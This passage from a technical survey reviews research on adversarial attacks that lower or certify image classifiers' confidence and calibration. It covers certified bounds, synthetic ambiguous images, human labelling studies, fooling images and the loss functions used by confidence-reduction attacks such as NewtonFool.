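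An operator could use these limits to guarantee coverage. If 600 of 1,000 images have a guaranteed confidence of at least 0.7, an attacker whose changes stay within the radius cannot push coverage below 60% at a threshold of 0.7, apart from the small chance of sampling error. The attacker also cannot change the labels of those 600 images, because a class with a probability above 0.5 is always the most likely one.

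The radius is small, however. On CIFAR-10, an L2 change of 0.25 amounts to changing every pixel value by about 1.2 brightness levels out of 255, while the attacks by Ledda and colleagues allowed changes of up to 8. The guarantee also covers only the smoothed classifier, so the operator must run the network many times for every image.

Obadinma and colleagues applied the method to images altered to lower or raise confidence. The guaranteed confidence did not differ significantly between the altered images and the originals, although the smoothed classifier's accuracy changed. The alterations were probably built against the ordinary network, in which case the noise may have masked much of their effect. An attack aimed at the smoothed classifier could do better, but it still could not break the guarantee within its radius. Obadinma and colleagues conclude that smoothing is too slow and inaccurate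 to replace other defences.

### Guarantees on calibration

A guarantee about a classifier's confidence does not ensure that the confidence is accurate, and Kumar and colleagues state that their method does not guarantee calibration. An attack can also worsen calibration without changing any predicted labels. In *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks*, Emde, Pinto and colleagues (2024) did this to an ImageNet classifier, raising its calibration error from 3.7% to 47.2% with a perturbation budget of 2/255.

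The guarantee requires that, within the radius, each image's label cannot change and its confidence must stay between a lower limit l and an upper limit u. Smoothing can establish both. These limits determine the worst possible Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the confidence and 1 for a correct answer or 0 for a wrong one. The score is worst when every correct answer has confidence l and every wrong answer has confidence u.

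Suppose an attack can change each confidence value by at most 0.10 in the earlier example of eight correct answers at 0.95 and two wrong ones at 0.65. The Brier score before the attack is 0.087. In the worst case, the attack lowers the correct answers to 0.85 and raises the wrong ones to 0.75, which gives a score of 0.131.

The worst ECE is harder to find because overconfidence and underconfidence can cancel within a bin. Suppose an attacker can set the confidence of one correct and one wrong answer anywhere between 0.55 and 0.75, and both fall in a single bin. The Brier score is worst when the correct answer is at 0.55 and the wrong one is at 0.75, which gives an ECE of 0.15. Raising both to 0.75 gives an ECE of 0.25. The attacker therefore maximizes the ECE here by making the classifier more confident, so we can't tell from a limit on ECE how much confidence can be lost.

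Emde and colleagues treat the search as a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. They assign each answer to a bin and set its confidence within its limits so as to maximise the ECE. Their iterative method is not guaranteed to find the true maximum, so they call the result an approximate certificate. A weaker, gradient-based search gave values up to about 0.2 lower, which shows how much a solver can miss. The estimate could instead be too high, because the limits on confidence may be wider than any real attack could exploit.

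The next table gives their main results on CIFAR-10. Certified accuracy is the share of images that the classifier labels correctly and whose label no attack within the radius can change. The second column converts each radius into an equal change to every pixel value. The last column covers networks that Emde and colleagues trained further on images perturbed to worsen calibration, and shows the better of two versions of that training.

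| L2 radius | Change per value (out of 255) | Certified accuracy | Approximate worst ECE, usual adversarial training | Approximate worst ECE, calibration training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.2 | 83–86% | 10.9% | 10.0% |
| 0.20 | 0.9 | 74–78% | 27.8% | 27.1% |
| 0.50 | 2.3 | 56–59% | 49.3% | 41.3% |
| 1.00 | 4.6 | 35–38% | 56.4% | 47.1% |

With ten classes, the general limit of 1 − q/K is at least 90%, so even the largest of these values is well below it. But an ECE of 47% would make the confidence useless for most purposes, and the calculation leaves out images whose labels the method cannot guarantee at that radius. Calibration training helped mainly at the two larger radii, and on ImageNet the difference was only 1–2%.

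*CalCErt* gives upper limits on the calibration error in each confidence bin for a medical image classifier, without retraining it. The method relies on a Lipschitz bound, a limit on how fast the confidence can change as the image changes. If the confidence can change by at most 2 for each unit of L2 distance, an attack with a radius of 0.05 can lower it by at most 0.1. The method combines this limit with the calibration error measured on sample images and an allowance for sampling error. Separate limits for each bin could be useful in a hospital that sends a doctor only the scans below a confidence threshold, since an average over all the bins could hide a large error near that threshold.

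## Experiments that build an image to give a chosen low confidence

A researcher can choose a classifier's output first and then search for an image that produces it. Experiments of this kind show how easy it is to obtain a chosen low confidence and what the resulting images look like.

### Building an image from one reference

*BOSS* presents Bidirectional One-Shot Synthesis. The method is "bidirectional" because the image must meet one condition on its appearance and another on the classifier's output. It is "one-shot" because it needs only one reference image, whereas most image generators learn from thousands. The attacker needs full access to the classifier.

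The image comes from a generator, a small neural network that turns a list of random numbers into pixels. The method works as follows:

1. Draw 100 random numbers between 0 and 1, and keep them fixed from then on.
2. Feed them to the generator, and run the classifier on the resulting image.
3. Compute the loss. This is the mean squared difference between the pixels of the image and those of the reference, plus a weight λ times the cross-entropy between the classifier's output and the requested output.
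4. Adjust the generator's weights to reduce the loss, leaving the classifier's weights alone.
5. Stop if the image and the output are both close enough to the request, or if the allowed number of rounds runs out. Otherwise update λ and return to step 2.

The method changes the image only by optimising the generator's weights. Each finished generator produces one image, so the attacker has to start again for the next. *BOSS* acknowledges that this makes the method more like attacks that alter an image directly than like the usual generators.

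The weight λ, which starts at 0.001, sets how much the output matters relative to the image's appearance. After each round, the method divides the tolerated distance from the requested output by the actual distance and multiplies the result by 0.001. It adds this amount to λ if the output is outside the tolerance and subtracts it if the output is inside, stopping at zero. With a tolerance of 0.2 and an actual distance of 0.4, λ rises from 0.001 to 0.0015. If the distance drops to 0.1, the method subtracts 0.002 and λ becomes zero. The next rounds improve only the picture, until the output drifts outside the tolerance and λ starts to rise again. Oddly, this rule raises λ most slowly when the output is furthest from the target, with an increase of only 0.00025 at a distance of 0.8.

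With ten classes, a requested confidence of 0.6 leaves 0.4/9, or 0.044, for each of the other nine. For the handwritten 7 in the earlier example, this requires a logit of 2.6 for the 7 and 0 for every other digit. The logit for the 1 must therefore fall from 2 to 0, the same as the other eight.

The half-and-half request for a boundary image has lower confidence than the 0.6 request, but it also has much lower entropy, at 0.69 nats compared with 1.55. A system that rejects outputs with confidence below 0.55 would therefore reject the boundary image and accept the other, while one that rejects outputs with entropy above 1 nat would do the reverse. An attacker who wants to trigger rejections needs to know which measure the system uses.

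### The test on handwritten digits

NewtonFool alters an existing image in small steps. The comparison with it used MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and a requested confidence of 0.6. The table adds the similarity scores to the figures given earlier.

| Images | Accuracy | Mean true-label confidence | Mean similarity (SSIM) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 98.1% | 99.1% | 100% |
| BOSS | 98.1% | 66.7% | 87.9% |
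| NewtonFool | 75.5% | 67.9% | 97.0% |

This is a weak test of NewtonFool because that method is meant to cause wrong labels, so the lost accuracy is partly a sign that it worked. NewtonFool also changed the images much less, and the table doesn't compare the two methods at the same level of similarity.

BOSS has an advantage that the mean doesn't show. NewtonFool changed the label on at least 22.6% of the images, and the original label's probability on those must be below 50%. For the overall mean to be 67.9%, the images that kept their label must average at least 73%. BOSS kept nearly all the labels, so its mean of about 67% is roughly the average for images that kept their label.

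The 99.1% figure for the unaltered images is probably not the mean confidence in the true label. With an accuracy of 98.1%, that mean could be at most about 99.05%, and only if the true label had 100% confidence on every correctly classified image and almost 50% on every misclassified one. The unchanged accuracy is also puzzling, because the target confidence for the correct label was 0.6, so a successful run on a misclassified image should have corrected the classification. Both results would make sense if the researchers had used the classifier's original prediction in place of the correct label.

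BOSS targeted a confidence of 60% and got 66.7%, probably because the search stops as soon as the output is within the tolerance of 0.2. The stated similarity limit is 0.85, but the formula measures distance as 1 − SSIM, so taken literally the method would accept any image with an SSIM of 0.15 or more. The observed mean similarity of 87.9% suggests that the researchers meant 0.85 as a minimum SSIM.

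All the confidence-reduction figures are for MNIST. For colour photographs, *BOSS* shows individual examples of low-confidence and boundary images, but it reports measurements only for a different task, forcing a chosen wrong label on CIFAR-10 images. In that test, the largest change to any pixel value averaged about 27 brightness levels out of 255, more than three times the limit of 8 that Ledda and colleagues used on the same data set. An attack by Carlini and Wagner reached similar confidence in the wrong label with a smaller L2 change (0.78, against 1.16 for *BOSS*), but it took 96 seconds per image rather than 17 and succeeded on 95% of attempts rather than 100%. A moderate loss of confidence may need less change than a confident wrong label, but *BOSS* does not measure this on photographs.

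### Searching for a tie between two classes

An attacker who wants only a tie doesn't need to specify the whole output. *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) infers from the existence of adversarial examples that most natural images lie close to a decision boundary. It also notes that networks tend to withstand random noise, so an attacker is unlikely to reach the boundary by changing pixels at random. Finding the nearest tie exactly is too hard in a deep network, so researchers use approximate searches.

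In *Characterizing the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks*, Karimi, Derr and Tang (2019) approach the boundary from both sides using two autoencoders, networks that compress an image and then reconstruct it. To find a tie between the digits 1 and 2, they train one autoencoder to reproduce images of 1s with small changes, so that the images still look like 1s but the classifier labels them 2. They train the other to change these altered images so that the classifier labels them 1 again. This gives pairs of similar images on opposite sides of the boundary.

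The method then runs a binary search between the two images. Each step averages them pixel by pixel and classifies the result. The average replaces whichever image has the same label. The search ends when the probabilities of the two classes differ by less than 0.0001, and it fails if the average gets a third label.

Karimi and colleagues compared this with running the binary search directly between real training images, paired either at random or by how similarly the classifier represented them. They tested two networks and one pair of classes on each of three data sets. On MNIST, the full method found a tie in about 99% of attempts, against 23–86% for the simpler searches. It succeeded in 93–99% of attempts on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures, against 8–33%, and in 71–74% on CIFAR-10, against 12–38%. Karimi and colleagues attribute the failures of the simpler searches to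 other classes lying on the straight line between two distant images.

The simpler searches also produced unnatural images, such as a pair of trousers superimposed on a pullover. The researchers judged the full method's borderline digits and clothes by eye and thought they looked ordinary. On CIFAR-10, however, the autoencoders lost the colours of the photographs. The success rates measure only how often the search found a tie, not how natural the images look.

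Because a tie only caps the confidence at 0.5, this search is not enough for an attacker who wants a particular entropy.

### How often realistic images get low confidence

An image computed to produce a tie between classes may be one that the classifier would almost never be given. In *Bayes-TrEx*, Booth, Zhou and colleagues (2020) therefore look for images that are typical of a data set and produce a requested output. They first train a generator on the data set, so that typical random inputs give typical images. A sampling program then moves through these inputs in small steps, favouring typical ones whose images produce an output close to the request. The program accepts close outputs because exact matches are too rare to find by sampling.

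The sampled images had confidences close to those requested. When Booth and colleagues asked for 0.5 each for 1 and 7, the images averaged 0.49 for each digit. A request for 0.6 for 8 and 0.4 for 9 gave averages of 0.58 and 0.37. The method found ambiguous images for 38 of the 45 possible pairs of digits, but none for some dissimilar pairs such as 0 and 7. Only 12 of the 10,000 images in the MNIST test set had two classes with probabilities between 40% and 60%, so an ordinary test set gives very little information about how a system handles ambiguous outputs.

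They also sampled images for which all ten digits were equally probable. These images were very blurry and did not look like real digits. They note that even a person would struggle to write something that resembled every digit equally.

Image quality also affected searches for two-way ties. The successful searches used a variational autoencoder, a generator that tends to make blurry pictures. The search rarely succeeded with a generative adversarial network, which makes sharper ones. This could have been because the sampling program could not work with the sharper generator, or because the classifier seldom gave ambiguous outputs on sharp digits. To find out which, Booth and colleagues trained a classifier to split its probability equally between each digit and the next, so that it would rate an ordinary 0 as equally likely to be a 0 or a 1. With this classifier and the same sharp generator,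 the search succeeded for all ten pairs. They concluded that ordinary classifiers rarely give ambiguous outputs on sharp, realistic digits.

This control was much easier than the original task, because nearly every digit was ambiguous to the retrained classifier. It shows that the search works with the sharp generator when ambiguous images are common, but the search could still miss a small group of them. The experiment therefore supports the claim that ambiguous images are rare, but doesn't rule them out. This is consistent with the ordinary-looking ties that Karimi and colleagues found, since a small, carefully computed change can move a sharp digit to the boundary even if almost no naturally drawn digit lies there.

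A classifier that gives no ambiguous outputs can still be a poor one. Booth and colleagues also tested a network on computer-rendered scenes of cubes, spheres and cylinders and found no ambiguous examples. The network was right only about 60% of the time, so they took the lack of ambiguous examples as a sign of overconfidence.

Diffusion models can also generate images, by starting from random noise and removing some of it at each of many steps. *Deceptive Diffusion* (2024) first trains one on ordinary MNIST digits, and a classifier gives 99.5% of its images the intended label. The study's main goal is to generate images that get the wrong label, so it does not show whether a diffusion model can generate images that get a requested low confidence.

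*Uncertainty-Aware ControlNet* (2025) steers a diffusion model towards a chosen level of uncertainty when generating synthetic retinal scans. At each of 1,000 steps, the method combines the noise predictions of two networks, one that controls the scan's content and one that controls its uncertainty. Higher requested uncertainty gives noisier scans with fewer visible layers. The scans are meant for segmentation, in which a network labels each pixel, and the requested value is an average over the image rather than a classifier's confidence. A noisy scan with missing layers is also harder to interpret, whereas a confidence-reduction attack tries to raise uncertainty without removing the information a reader needs.

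### Strange images with high confidence

An image can be unlike anything in the training data and still get high confidence. *Network Inversion for Generating Confidently Classified Counterfeits* (Suhail and Sethi, 2025) trains a generator against a fixed classifier, much as BOSS does, but targets a probability of 1 for a single class and uses no reference image. It shows examples of unnatural images that get near-perfect confidence from classifiers trained on four small data sets, but reports no success rates.

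The best-known experiment of this kind is in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014). It used an evolutionary algorithm that stored, for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, the image to which the classifier had given the highest probability so far. The algorithm repeatedly picked a stored image, altered it at random and ran the classifier on the result. If the new image had a higher probability for any class than the image stored for that class, it replaced the stored image.

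In one version, the algorithm changed pixel values independently, which produced images resembling television static. In another, it evolved small networks that computed a colour from each pixel's position, which produced regular patterns with stripes, symmetry and repeated shapes. For AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier, the median probability of the intended class reached 88.1% with patterns and 21.6% with static. On 50,000 real ImageNet validation images, the classifier's median confidence was 60.3% overall, 86.7% when it was right and 33.7% when it was wrong. A system with a confidence threshold of 80% would have accepted most of the evolved patterns and rejected most of the real photographs.

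The figures for evolved and real images are not fully comparable, because the algorithm searched for images with the highest probability, while nobody selected the photographs for theirs. The experiment shows that an attacker can find strange images that get high confidence, but not that most strange images do, and the poor result with static suggests that many don't.

Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the effect comes from how a classifier divides the space of possible images. Training only requires the classifier to separate the classes, so the region it assigns to a class can extend far beyond any real example. An image far from every boundary can get high confidence, however little it resembles the training data. Moving an image away from natural images therefore doesn't reliably lower confidence, so an attacker has to move it towards a boundary.

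The patterns had lower scores for cats and dogs, which make up many of the ImageNet classes. One explanation from Nguyen and colleagues is that an image with one breed's features also raises the scores of similar breeds, so the softmax divides the probability among them. The classifier might then assign low confidence to each breed even if most of the probability went to dogs.

*SPOOF* (Gupta, Adami and Dolson, 2025) repeats the 2014 experiments on AlexNet and two later networks, ResNet-50 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16. It also tests a simpler query-only attack. The attack starts with a black image and repeatedly picks a random pixel and changes one of its three colour values, also chosen at random, to a random new value. It keeps each change only if the probability of the intended class rises. The table gives the median probability of the intended class for each method and the number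 of queries allowed per class.

| Network | Patterns, 2,000 queries | Static, 8,000 queries | Patterns, 50,000 queries | Static, 50,000 queries | SPOOF, 50,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 90.8% | 25.9% | 99.2% | 99.9% | 96.9% |
| ResNet-50 | 51.6% | 28.7% | 81.8% | 79.5% | 98.0% |
| ViT-B/16 | 79.5% | 95.1% | 92.4% | 99.5% | 99.6% |

The results for AlexNet with the original query limits are close to those of 2014. With 50,000 queries, even static reached a median of 99.9%, so its poor result in 2014 was largely due to the short search. SPOOF's advantage also depends on the query limit. When all three methods had 50,000 queries, SPOOF had a clear lead only on ResNet-50, but its images were much emptier, with only 1–4% of the pixels changed from black.

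The medians are more favorable to the attacker than the means. On AlexNet, SPOOF's mean was only 75.4%, and it obtained the intended label for 89% of the classes. On ViT-B/16, it succeeded for every class, with a mean of 99.4%. The transformer was the easiest of the three models to fool with SPOOF, so using a newer design did not prevent the attack.

Both research teams tried teaching the classifier to recognise fooling images as an additional class. When Nguyen and colleagues trained a new ImageNet network with 9,000 evolved patterns added to the data set, the median confidence in the original classes for newly evolved patterns fell from 88.1% to 11.7%. The new network may still have been confident about those patterns, but assigned them to the added class. The same approach failed on MNIST, where the median was still 99.2% after 14 rounds of retraining.

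Gupta and colleagues retrained only the final layer of each network. The median for patterns on AlexNet fell from 90.8% to 84.0%, a much smaller drop than in 2014, perhaps because the earlier layers stayed the same. The median for static on ResNet-50 fell much further, from 79.5% to 2.6%. SPOOF, with its limit raised to 150,000 queries, still reached medians of 97% or more on all three retrained networks.

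## Studies that ask people about images a classifier finds uncertain

A classifier may give an image a probability of 0.5 for a 3 and 0.5 for a 5. Those probabilities are appropriate if human readers are evenly split between the two digits, but underconfident if 98 out of 100 readers call it a 3. The output is the same in both cases, so researchers have to show the image to people to tell them apart.

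### Asking people to label uncertain images

The oldest evidence comes from active learning, in which people label the images the classifier is least sure about. A program can pick these images from a pool of real ones or generate them (query synthesis).

Baum and Lang first tested query learning on artificial problems in which a known network supplied the labels, so every query had a definite answer. In *Query Learning Can Work Poorly when a Human Oracle Is Used* (1992), they reported trying it on handwritten digits with a person supplying the labels. The attempt failed because the algorithm relied on correct labels, and people could not reliably label a typical query, which was a blur midway between a 5 and a 7. Both the classifier and the people were unsure about these blurs, but an image that resembles no digit is different from one that people could read as either of two digits.

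Zhu and Bento (2017), in *Generative Adversarial Active Learning*, tried again with a generative adversarial network, which makes more realistic images. Their classifier was a linear support vector machine, which separates two classes with a flat boundary and gives an image's distance from that boundary instead of a probability. They trained the generator on unlabelled images of both classes and the classifier on 50 labelled ones. They then searched the generator's inputs for ones that produced images close to the boundary, had people label ten of these images, and retrained the classifier with the new labels. They repeated this until the labelling budget ran out.

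The method helped a classifier tell 5s from 7s in digits from a different collection than its training images. The classifier reached 76.4% accuracy after training on 250 generated images, compared with 67.9% for 250 ordinary images and 70.4% for all 11,000. On test digits from the same collection as the training images, accuracy started to fall after about 100 labels. Zhu and Bento suspect this happened because the generator kept producing similar images near the boundary. The gain on the other collection suggests that people could read many of the generated digits, but the paper doesn't report how often they agreed on the labels.

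Photographs were harder to label. The labellers could not confidently identify most of the generated cats and dogs, so Zhu and Bento switched to cars and horses and let the labellers skip any image they could not identify. This kept bad labels out of the training data but also removed the images people were unsure about, and Zhu and Bento don't report how many there were.

Later methods avoided the problem by having people label real images. *Adversarial Sampling for Active Learning* (Mayer and Timofte, 2018) generates a high-entropy image, finds similar real images in the pool and has people label those. *Bayesian Generative Active Deep Learning* (2019) starts with a real image and generates a new one based on it. These designs make labelling easier, but they can't show whether people would find the synthetic images ambiguous.

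Even a readable image can be a poor choice for labelling if it is ambiguous, because one more label won't settle it. Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, simulated this with a pool of 1,000 ordinary digits and 60,000 ambiguous ones. They started with 20 labelled digits and added five at a time. Accuracy peaked at about 50% when they chose the images with the highest entropy, but reached 70% with 240 labels when they chose images whose representations in the network were least like those of its training images.

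### Test sets of ambiguous images

Weiss, García Gómez and Tonella (2022), in *Generating and Detecting True Ambiguity*, call an image truly ambiguous if more than one class has a nonzero probability of being correct. True ambiguity depends on the image and the task, whereas a decision boundary depends on the classifier. An image on the boundary may therefore be ambiguous, clear or not a valid example of any class.

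They illustrated the difference with the 300 MNIST test digits for which a standard classifier's predictions had the highest entropy. They inspected these themselves and judged only 18 to be possibly ambiguous. The other 282 were either invalid or clear digits that the classifier should have recognised. Even if they missed half of the ambiguous digits, high entropy would still have been a poor guide to ambiguity.

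Test sets for ambiguity need images made for the purpose. Mukhoti and colleagues made one called Ambiguous-MNIST. According to Weiss and colleagues, Mukhoti's team generated a very large number of digits with a variational autoencoder and filtered them with two techniques for predicting a classifier's mistakes. Weiss and colleagues call this circular, because a test set chosen with one uncertainty measure may favour similar measures. They also found that 37% of the supposedly ambiguous images had only one label.

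AmbiGuess, a method from Weiss and colleagues, generates ambiguous images without using the classifier under test. It trains small autoencoders on two classes at a time, such as 3s and 8s. Training separates the compressed codes for the two classes into clusters with a gap between them, and codes from the gap produce images that combine features of both classes. A second network, trained along with the autoencoder, estimates the probability of each class. For the test set, Weiss and colleagues kept only images whose two probabilities differed by at most 0.25, so neither class had more than 0.625. They made 20,000 training images and 10,000 test images for each of two datasets, MNIST and Fashion-MNIST.

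They checked the images by running four kinds of classifier on each and averaging the results. The table gives the figures for digits, with and without ambiguous images in the training data.

| Test digits | Ambiguous images in training | Correct label ranked first | Correct label in top two | Mean entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AmbiGuess | Yes | 53% | 98% | 1.22 |
| AmbiGuess | No | 42% | 64% | 0.73 |
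| Ambiguous-MNIST | Yes | 72% | 91% | 0.88 |
| Ambiguous-MNIST | No | 65% | 85% | 0.68 |
| Ordinary MNIST | No | 97% | 99% | 0.10 |

Weiss and colleagues take the first row as evidence that their images are ambiguous between the intended digits. But the classifiers in that row had trained on 20,000 images from the same generator with the same kind of labels, so they had learned which pairs to predict. For classifiers trained only on ordinary digits, the top two classes were the intended pair for just 32% of the images. The ideal output, an even split between two digits, has an entropy of 0.69 nats, or 1 bit. The mean entropy in the first row is 1.22, which is higher in either unit, so the classifiers often spread probability over more than two digits.

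The only human check was the researchers' own review of 300 images from each set. They considered few of the digits clearly unambiguous or invalid. The clothing images were mostly overlays of two items, because few pairs of clothing classes can be ambiguous in reality. The researchers left an experiment with independent readers to future work.

### Detecting ambiguity

Weiss and colleagues then tested how well 16 uncertainty measures separated these images from ordinary ones. Each measure's score is the probability that it gives a random ambiguous image a higher uncertainty than a random ordinary one, so 0.5 is chance. The next table gives the scores of five measures, first for digits and then for clothing. "Wrong data set" means clothing shown to a digit classifier or the reverse, and "adversarial" means images altered to cause a wrong label.

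| Measure | Ambiguous | Corrupted | Wrong data set | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low confidence | 0.96 / 0.91 | 0.78 / 0.71 | 0.79 / 0.73 | 0.79 / 0.61 |
| Entropy | 0.97 / 0.92 | 0.78 / 0.72 | 0.79 / 0.74 | 0.79 / 0.61 |
| Disagreement among 20 networks | 0.84 / 0.57 | 0.84 / 0.76 | 0.88 / 0.70 | not tested |
| Distance from training images | 0.31 / 0.32 | 0.87 / 0.83 | 0.98 / 0.95 | 0.94 / 0.86 |
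| Autoencoder's reconstruction error | 0.62 / 0.53 | 0.84 / 0.77 | 1.00 / 0.49 | 0.95 / 0.80 |

Confidence and entropy detected ambiguity best, while the distance measure, which compares the network's internal representations, was much better at detecting unfamiliar images. Its score of about 0.3 for ambiguous images means they usually scored as more typical than ordinary images. These classifiers were also trained on AmbiGuess images, so the high scores for confidence and entropy are close to a best case.

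Mukhoti and colleagues found a similar split when they trained networks on a mix of ordinary and ambiguous digits and tested them on images of clothing. Entropy was high for ambiguous digits and low for clear ones, but it could take any value for clothing. In a network designed to keep dissimilar images apart in its internal representation, entropy scored 0.83 at separating clothing from digits, while a measure of how closely an image's representation matched those of the training images scored 0.999. The second measure scored only 0.71 in an older network without that design.

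A system that combines the two kinds of measure could respond differently to each kind of image. Weiss and colleagues give the example of a cancer classifier for ultrasound images. If the scan contains an implant that was rare in the training data, a human expert can label it. If the scan doesn't contain enough information, an expert may be no more certain than the classifier, and it is better to report the probability and let the patient decide about further tests.

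### An experiment with 246 people

Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs for Uncovering and Manipulating Human Perceptual Variability*, tested whether people disagree about images near a classifier's decision boundary. They generated the images with a diffusion model trained on MNIST, which they steered with classifiers in two ways. For half of the images, they aimed for one classifier to give two digits equal probability. For the other half, they aimed for two classifiers to each be confident in a different digit. Only the first half tests the effect of a single classifier's low confidence.

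The images also had to be readable. In a preliminary experiment, people judged whether each of about 20,000 generated images was a digit at all. A network trained on their answers helped steer the diffusion model and filter out images that people would probably reject. The results therefore apply to boundary images that passed this filter. Similar methods without a diffusion model trained on real digits often produced images that people labelled almost at random.

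In the main experiment, 400 people each labelled 500 images with a digit from 0 to 9. Wei and colleagues excluded 154 people who correctly labelled fewer than 70% of a set of ordinary check digits. This left 246 people and 116,715 answers to 19,943 images, or about six answers per image.

People agreed, or nearly agreed, on about half of the images. For nearly 80% of the images, at least four-fifths of the answers were one of the two intended digits. Wei and colleagues counted an image as a success if it met that threshold and each intended digit got at least 10% of the answers. With six answers, one person choosing the second digit could be enough to meet the 10% requirement. The success rate was over 35% for the pairs 1 and 7, 1 and 2, and 4 and 9, but under 3% for 1 and 8, 2 and 9, and 7 and 8.

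Six answers are too few to measure the ambiguity of one image. If a fifth of all people would read an image differently from the rest, six readers would still all give the majority answer about a quarter of the time. Errors can also make clear digits look ambiguous. If each reader mislabels 5% of clear digits, about a quarter of those digits will get at least one wrong answer out of six. Wei and colleagues tested whether the entropy of the answers was above zero, which does not show how much higher it was than for ordinary digits.

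However, carelessness doesn't explain all of the disagreement. People took longer on images they disagreed about, with a rank correlation of 0.55 between response time and the entropy of the answers. Further training on people's answers made the classifiers about 20 percentage points better at predicting those answers. Training on one person's answers added about 5 points more and improved predictions for 241 of the 246 people, so some of the differences between people were consistent.

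The most direct test compares the classifier's entropy with the entropy of people's answers. For one network, VGG, the rank correlation between the two was only 0.08, so its uncertainty was almost useless for predicting which images would divide people. The correlation rose to 0.74 after training on people's answers, so having only six answers per image cannot be the main reason it started so low. The low value may be partly due to the selection of images, because Wei and colleagues chose them for near-ties or confident disagreement. The correlation could be higher on ordinary digits.

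People disagreed more often about images to which two classifiers confidently gave different labels than about images on which one classifier was uncertain. When two classifiers favoured different digits, people chose the digit favoured by VGG or CORnet, both convolutional networks, nearly 60% of the time, but the digit favoured by a logistic regression about 20% of the time.

In a smaller experiment, Wei and colleagues trained a separate model for each of 18 people and generated images meant to make two particular people give different answers. The share of images on which a pair split between the two intended digits rose by only 3 percentage points. Among those images, the share on which each person gave their predicted answer rose by 12 points.

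The researchers repeated the main experiment with generated photographs in nine broad classes. These divided people more easily than digits did, especially pairs such as frog and turtle or crab and insect. A follow-up on faces, *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs for Uncovering Human Perceptual Variability on Facial Expressions* (2025), collected 22,450 answers from 66 people about the emotion in 1,678 images, or about 13 answers per image. If a fifth of people read an image differently from the majority, all 13 answers would match the majority only about 5% of the time.

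### Correct and mistaken low confidence

A classifier should have low confidence in an image that people disagree about, but low confidence is an error when people find the image clear. An unreadable image has no correct label, so a system should reject it. How an image was made gives some indication of which case applies, but every method produces more than one kind.

Searching near a classifier's decision boundary without a good model of real images tends to produce unreadable images, like the blurs between 5 and 7. A generator that stays close to real images produces a mix of clear and unclear images. In the experiment by Wei and colleagues, about half were clear or nearly clear to people. AmbiGuess is designed to produce ambiguous images and probably succeeds more often with digits than with clothing, but only its creators have checked. BOSS images and images with small perturbations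 both start from a clear image and stay close to it, so low confidence on them is more likely to be the classifier's error.

None of these studies showed people the same image before and after a confidence-reduction attack. Without that comparison, researchers can't rule out that some attacks lower confidence by making the image harder for people to read. A study that made the comparison would need ordinary digits as a control and enough answers per image to compare the distribution of people's answers with the classifier's probabilities. It would also need photographs, because a change that leaves a digit readable may hide the detail that distinguishes two dog breeds.

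## Experiments that lower confidence by slightly altering a real image

A classifier's confidence on a real photograph is often above 0.99, and an attacker has to lower it while changing the image only slightly. Most full-access attacks follow the gradient of a loss, the quantity they try to minimise, and their success depends on which loss they use. Carlini and Wagner compared several losses for label-changing attacks in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness* (2016) and found that the choice can greatly affect how well an attack works.

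### Choosing what to minimise

An attack that minimises the confidence itself can stall when the confidence is very high, because the softmax is nearly flat there, an effect usually called saturation. If the predicted class has probability p, a small fall in its logit lowers p at a rate of p(1 − p). For the handwritten 7 in the earlier example, with a confidence of 0.906, the rate is 0.085. If the logit for the 7 were 15 instead of 5, the confidence would be 0.999995 and the rate less than 0.000005. An attack that takes steps in proportion to the gradient would barely change such an image.

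Attackers therefore often minimise something else. One option is the cross-entropy to a uniform target, described earlier:

L = −(1/K) Σₖ ln pₖ

Another option is the gap between the predicted class k and its closest rival:

L = pₖ − maxⱼ≠ₖ pⱼ

The gap is zero when two classes tie for first place. The table shows how fast each loss changes as the logit for the digit 7 starts to fall. The logit for the digit 1 stays at 2, and the logits for the other eight digits stay at 0.

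| Loss | Rate at confidence 0.906 | Rate at confidence 0.999995 | Drives the output towards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the 7 | 0.085 | 0.000005 | zero for the 7 |
| Negative entropy | 0.34 | 0.00007 | equal probabilities |
| Gap between the top two probabilities | 0.13 | 0.000007 | a tie for first place |
| Gap between the top two logits | 1 | 1 | a tie for first place |
| Cross-entropy to a uniform target | 0.81 | 0.90 | equal probabilities |

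The gap between probabilities saturates almost as badly as the confidence does. Using the gap between logits avoids this problem, and the cross-entropy to the uniform distribution is steepest where the classifier is most confident.

Saturation is less of a problem for attacks that use only the sign of the gradient, as projected gradient descent usually does when the budget limits the change to each pixel. These attacks take full-sized steps however small the gradient is, unless it rounds to zero.

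When the size of the change is limited, aiming for a tie lowers confidence more than aiming for a uniform output does, but raises entropy less. Under the earlier assumptions about how pixel changes affect the logits of the 7, a change of size 2.12 produces a tie with the 1, at a confidence of 0.45 and an entropy of 1.18 nats. A change of the same size made straight towards ten equal logits lowers the confidence only to 0.61 but raises the entropy to 1.49 nats.

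### NewtonFool

*Objective Metrics and Gradient Descent Algorithms for Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (Jang, Wu and Jha, 2017) introduced NewtonFool, the attack that *BOSS* used for comparison. NewtonFool directly minimises p, the probability of the original label, and deals with saturation through its step size. It adapts Newton's method, which solves an equation by repeatedly approximating a curve with a straight line, to solve p = 0.

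At each step, the attack computes the gradient g of p and finds the smallest change to the image that would lower p by an amount δ if p followed a straight line:

d = −δ g / ‖g‖²

The planned reduction is the smaller of two limits:

δ = min(η‖x₀‖‖g‖, p − 1/K)

Here ‖x₀‖ is the L2 norm of the original image, and Jang and colleagues set η to 0.01. The first limit caps each step at 1% of the image's norm. The second stops the attack from aiming for a probability below 1/K, since a class below that cannot be the predicted one.

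Suppose the image has a norm of 10, p is 0.9 and there are ten classes. If the gradient has a norm of 0.5, the limits are 0.05 and 0.8, so the attack takes a step of length 0.1 that should lower p to 0.85. If the gradient has a norm of 0.001, the planned reduction shrinks to 0.0001 but the step is still 0.1 long, so the attack keeps moving even when the softmax is saturated. If the gradient has a norm of 20, the second limit applies and the step shortens to 0.04.

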